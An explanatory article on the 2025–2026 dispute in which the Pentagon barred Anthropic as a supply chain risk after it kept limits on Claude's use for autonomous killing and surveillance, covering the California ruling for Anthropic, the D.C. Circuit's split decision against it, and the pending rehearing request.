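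In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

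Concern about surveillance explains why the dispute centered on the phrase "all lawful uses". American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from private brokers, which Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, described to The Intercept as "a way to sidestep warrant requirements". In the past, analysts could read only a small part of such collections, which gave people some protection. An AI model could go through all the data and write a profile of every person in it. If each purchase is legal, a contract that forbids only unlawful uses may allow the government to make these profiles.

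The Pentagon's position also has some merit. A commander can't easily plan around a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support. Writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company is free to decline the government's business but not to keep control over how the military uses an essential tool. Anthropic had little such control in practice, because its restrictions were purely contractual and it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a use it disliked. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

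Hegseth chose to punish Anthropic instead. On 24 February 2026 he gave it until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government can use to shut a company out of defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

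### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had broken the law by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She relied heavily on the government's own conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and his department kept negotiating afterwards, telling Anthropic "we are very close here". The government had also dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude once the military was running it. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier.

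The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that reviews decisions under a broader procurement law from 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court found that the military's need for AI during a war outweighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

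On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the ruling. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law applies even without a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. The judges also disagreed with Lin on free speech, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation.

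Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she read the word as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not an open refusal to sell for certain purposes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson has the better argument on this point. Every developer shapes its models through training, so on the majority's reading any AI company could be a supply chain risk, and a company gets singled out for saying no. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Still, the two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case, and both courts assumed that the Pentagon may buy from someone else.

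On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Employees of Google and OpenAI had already filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. As of 20 November 2026, the court had not decided whether to do so, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force.
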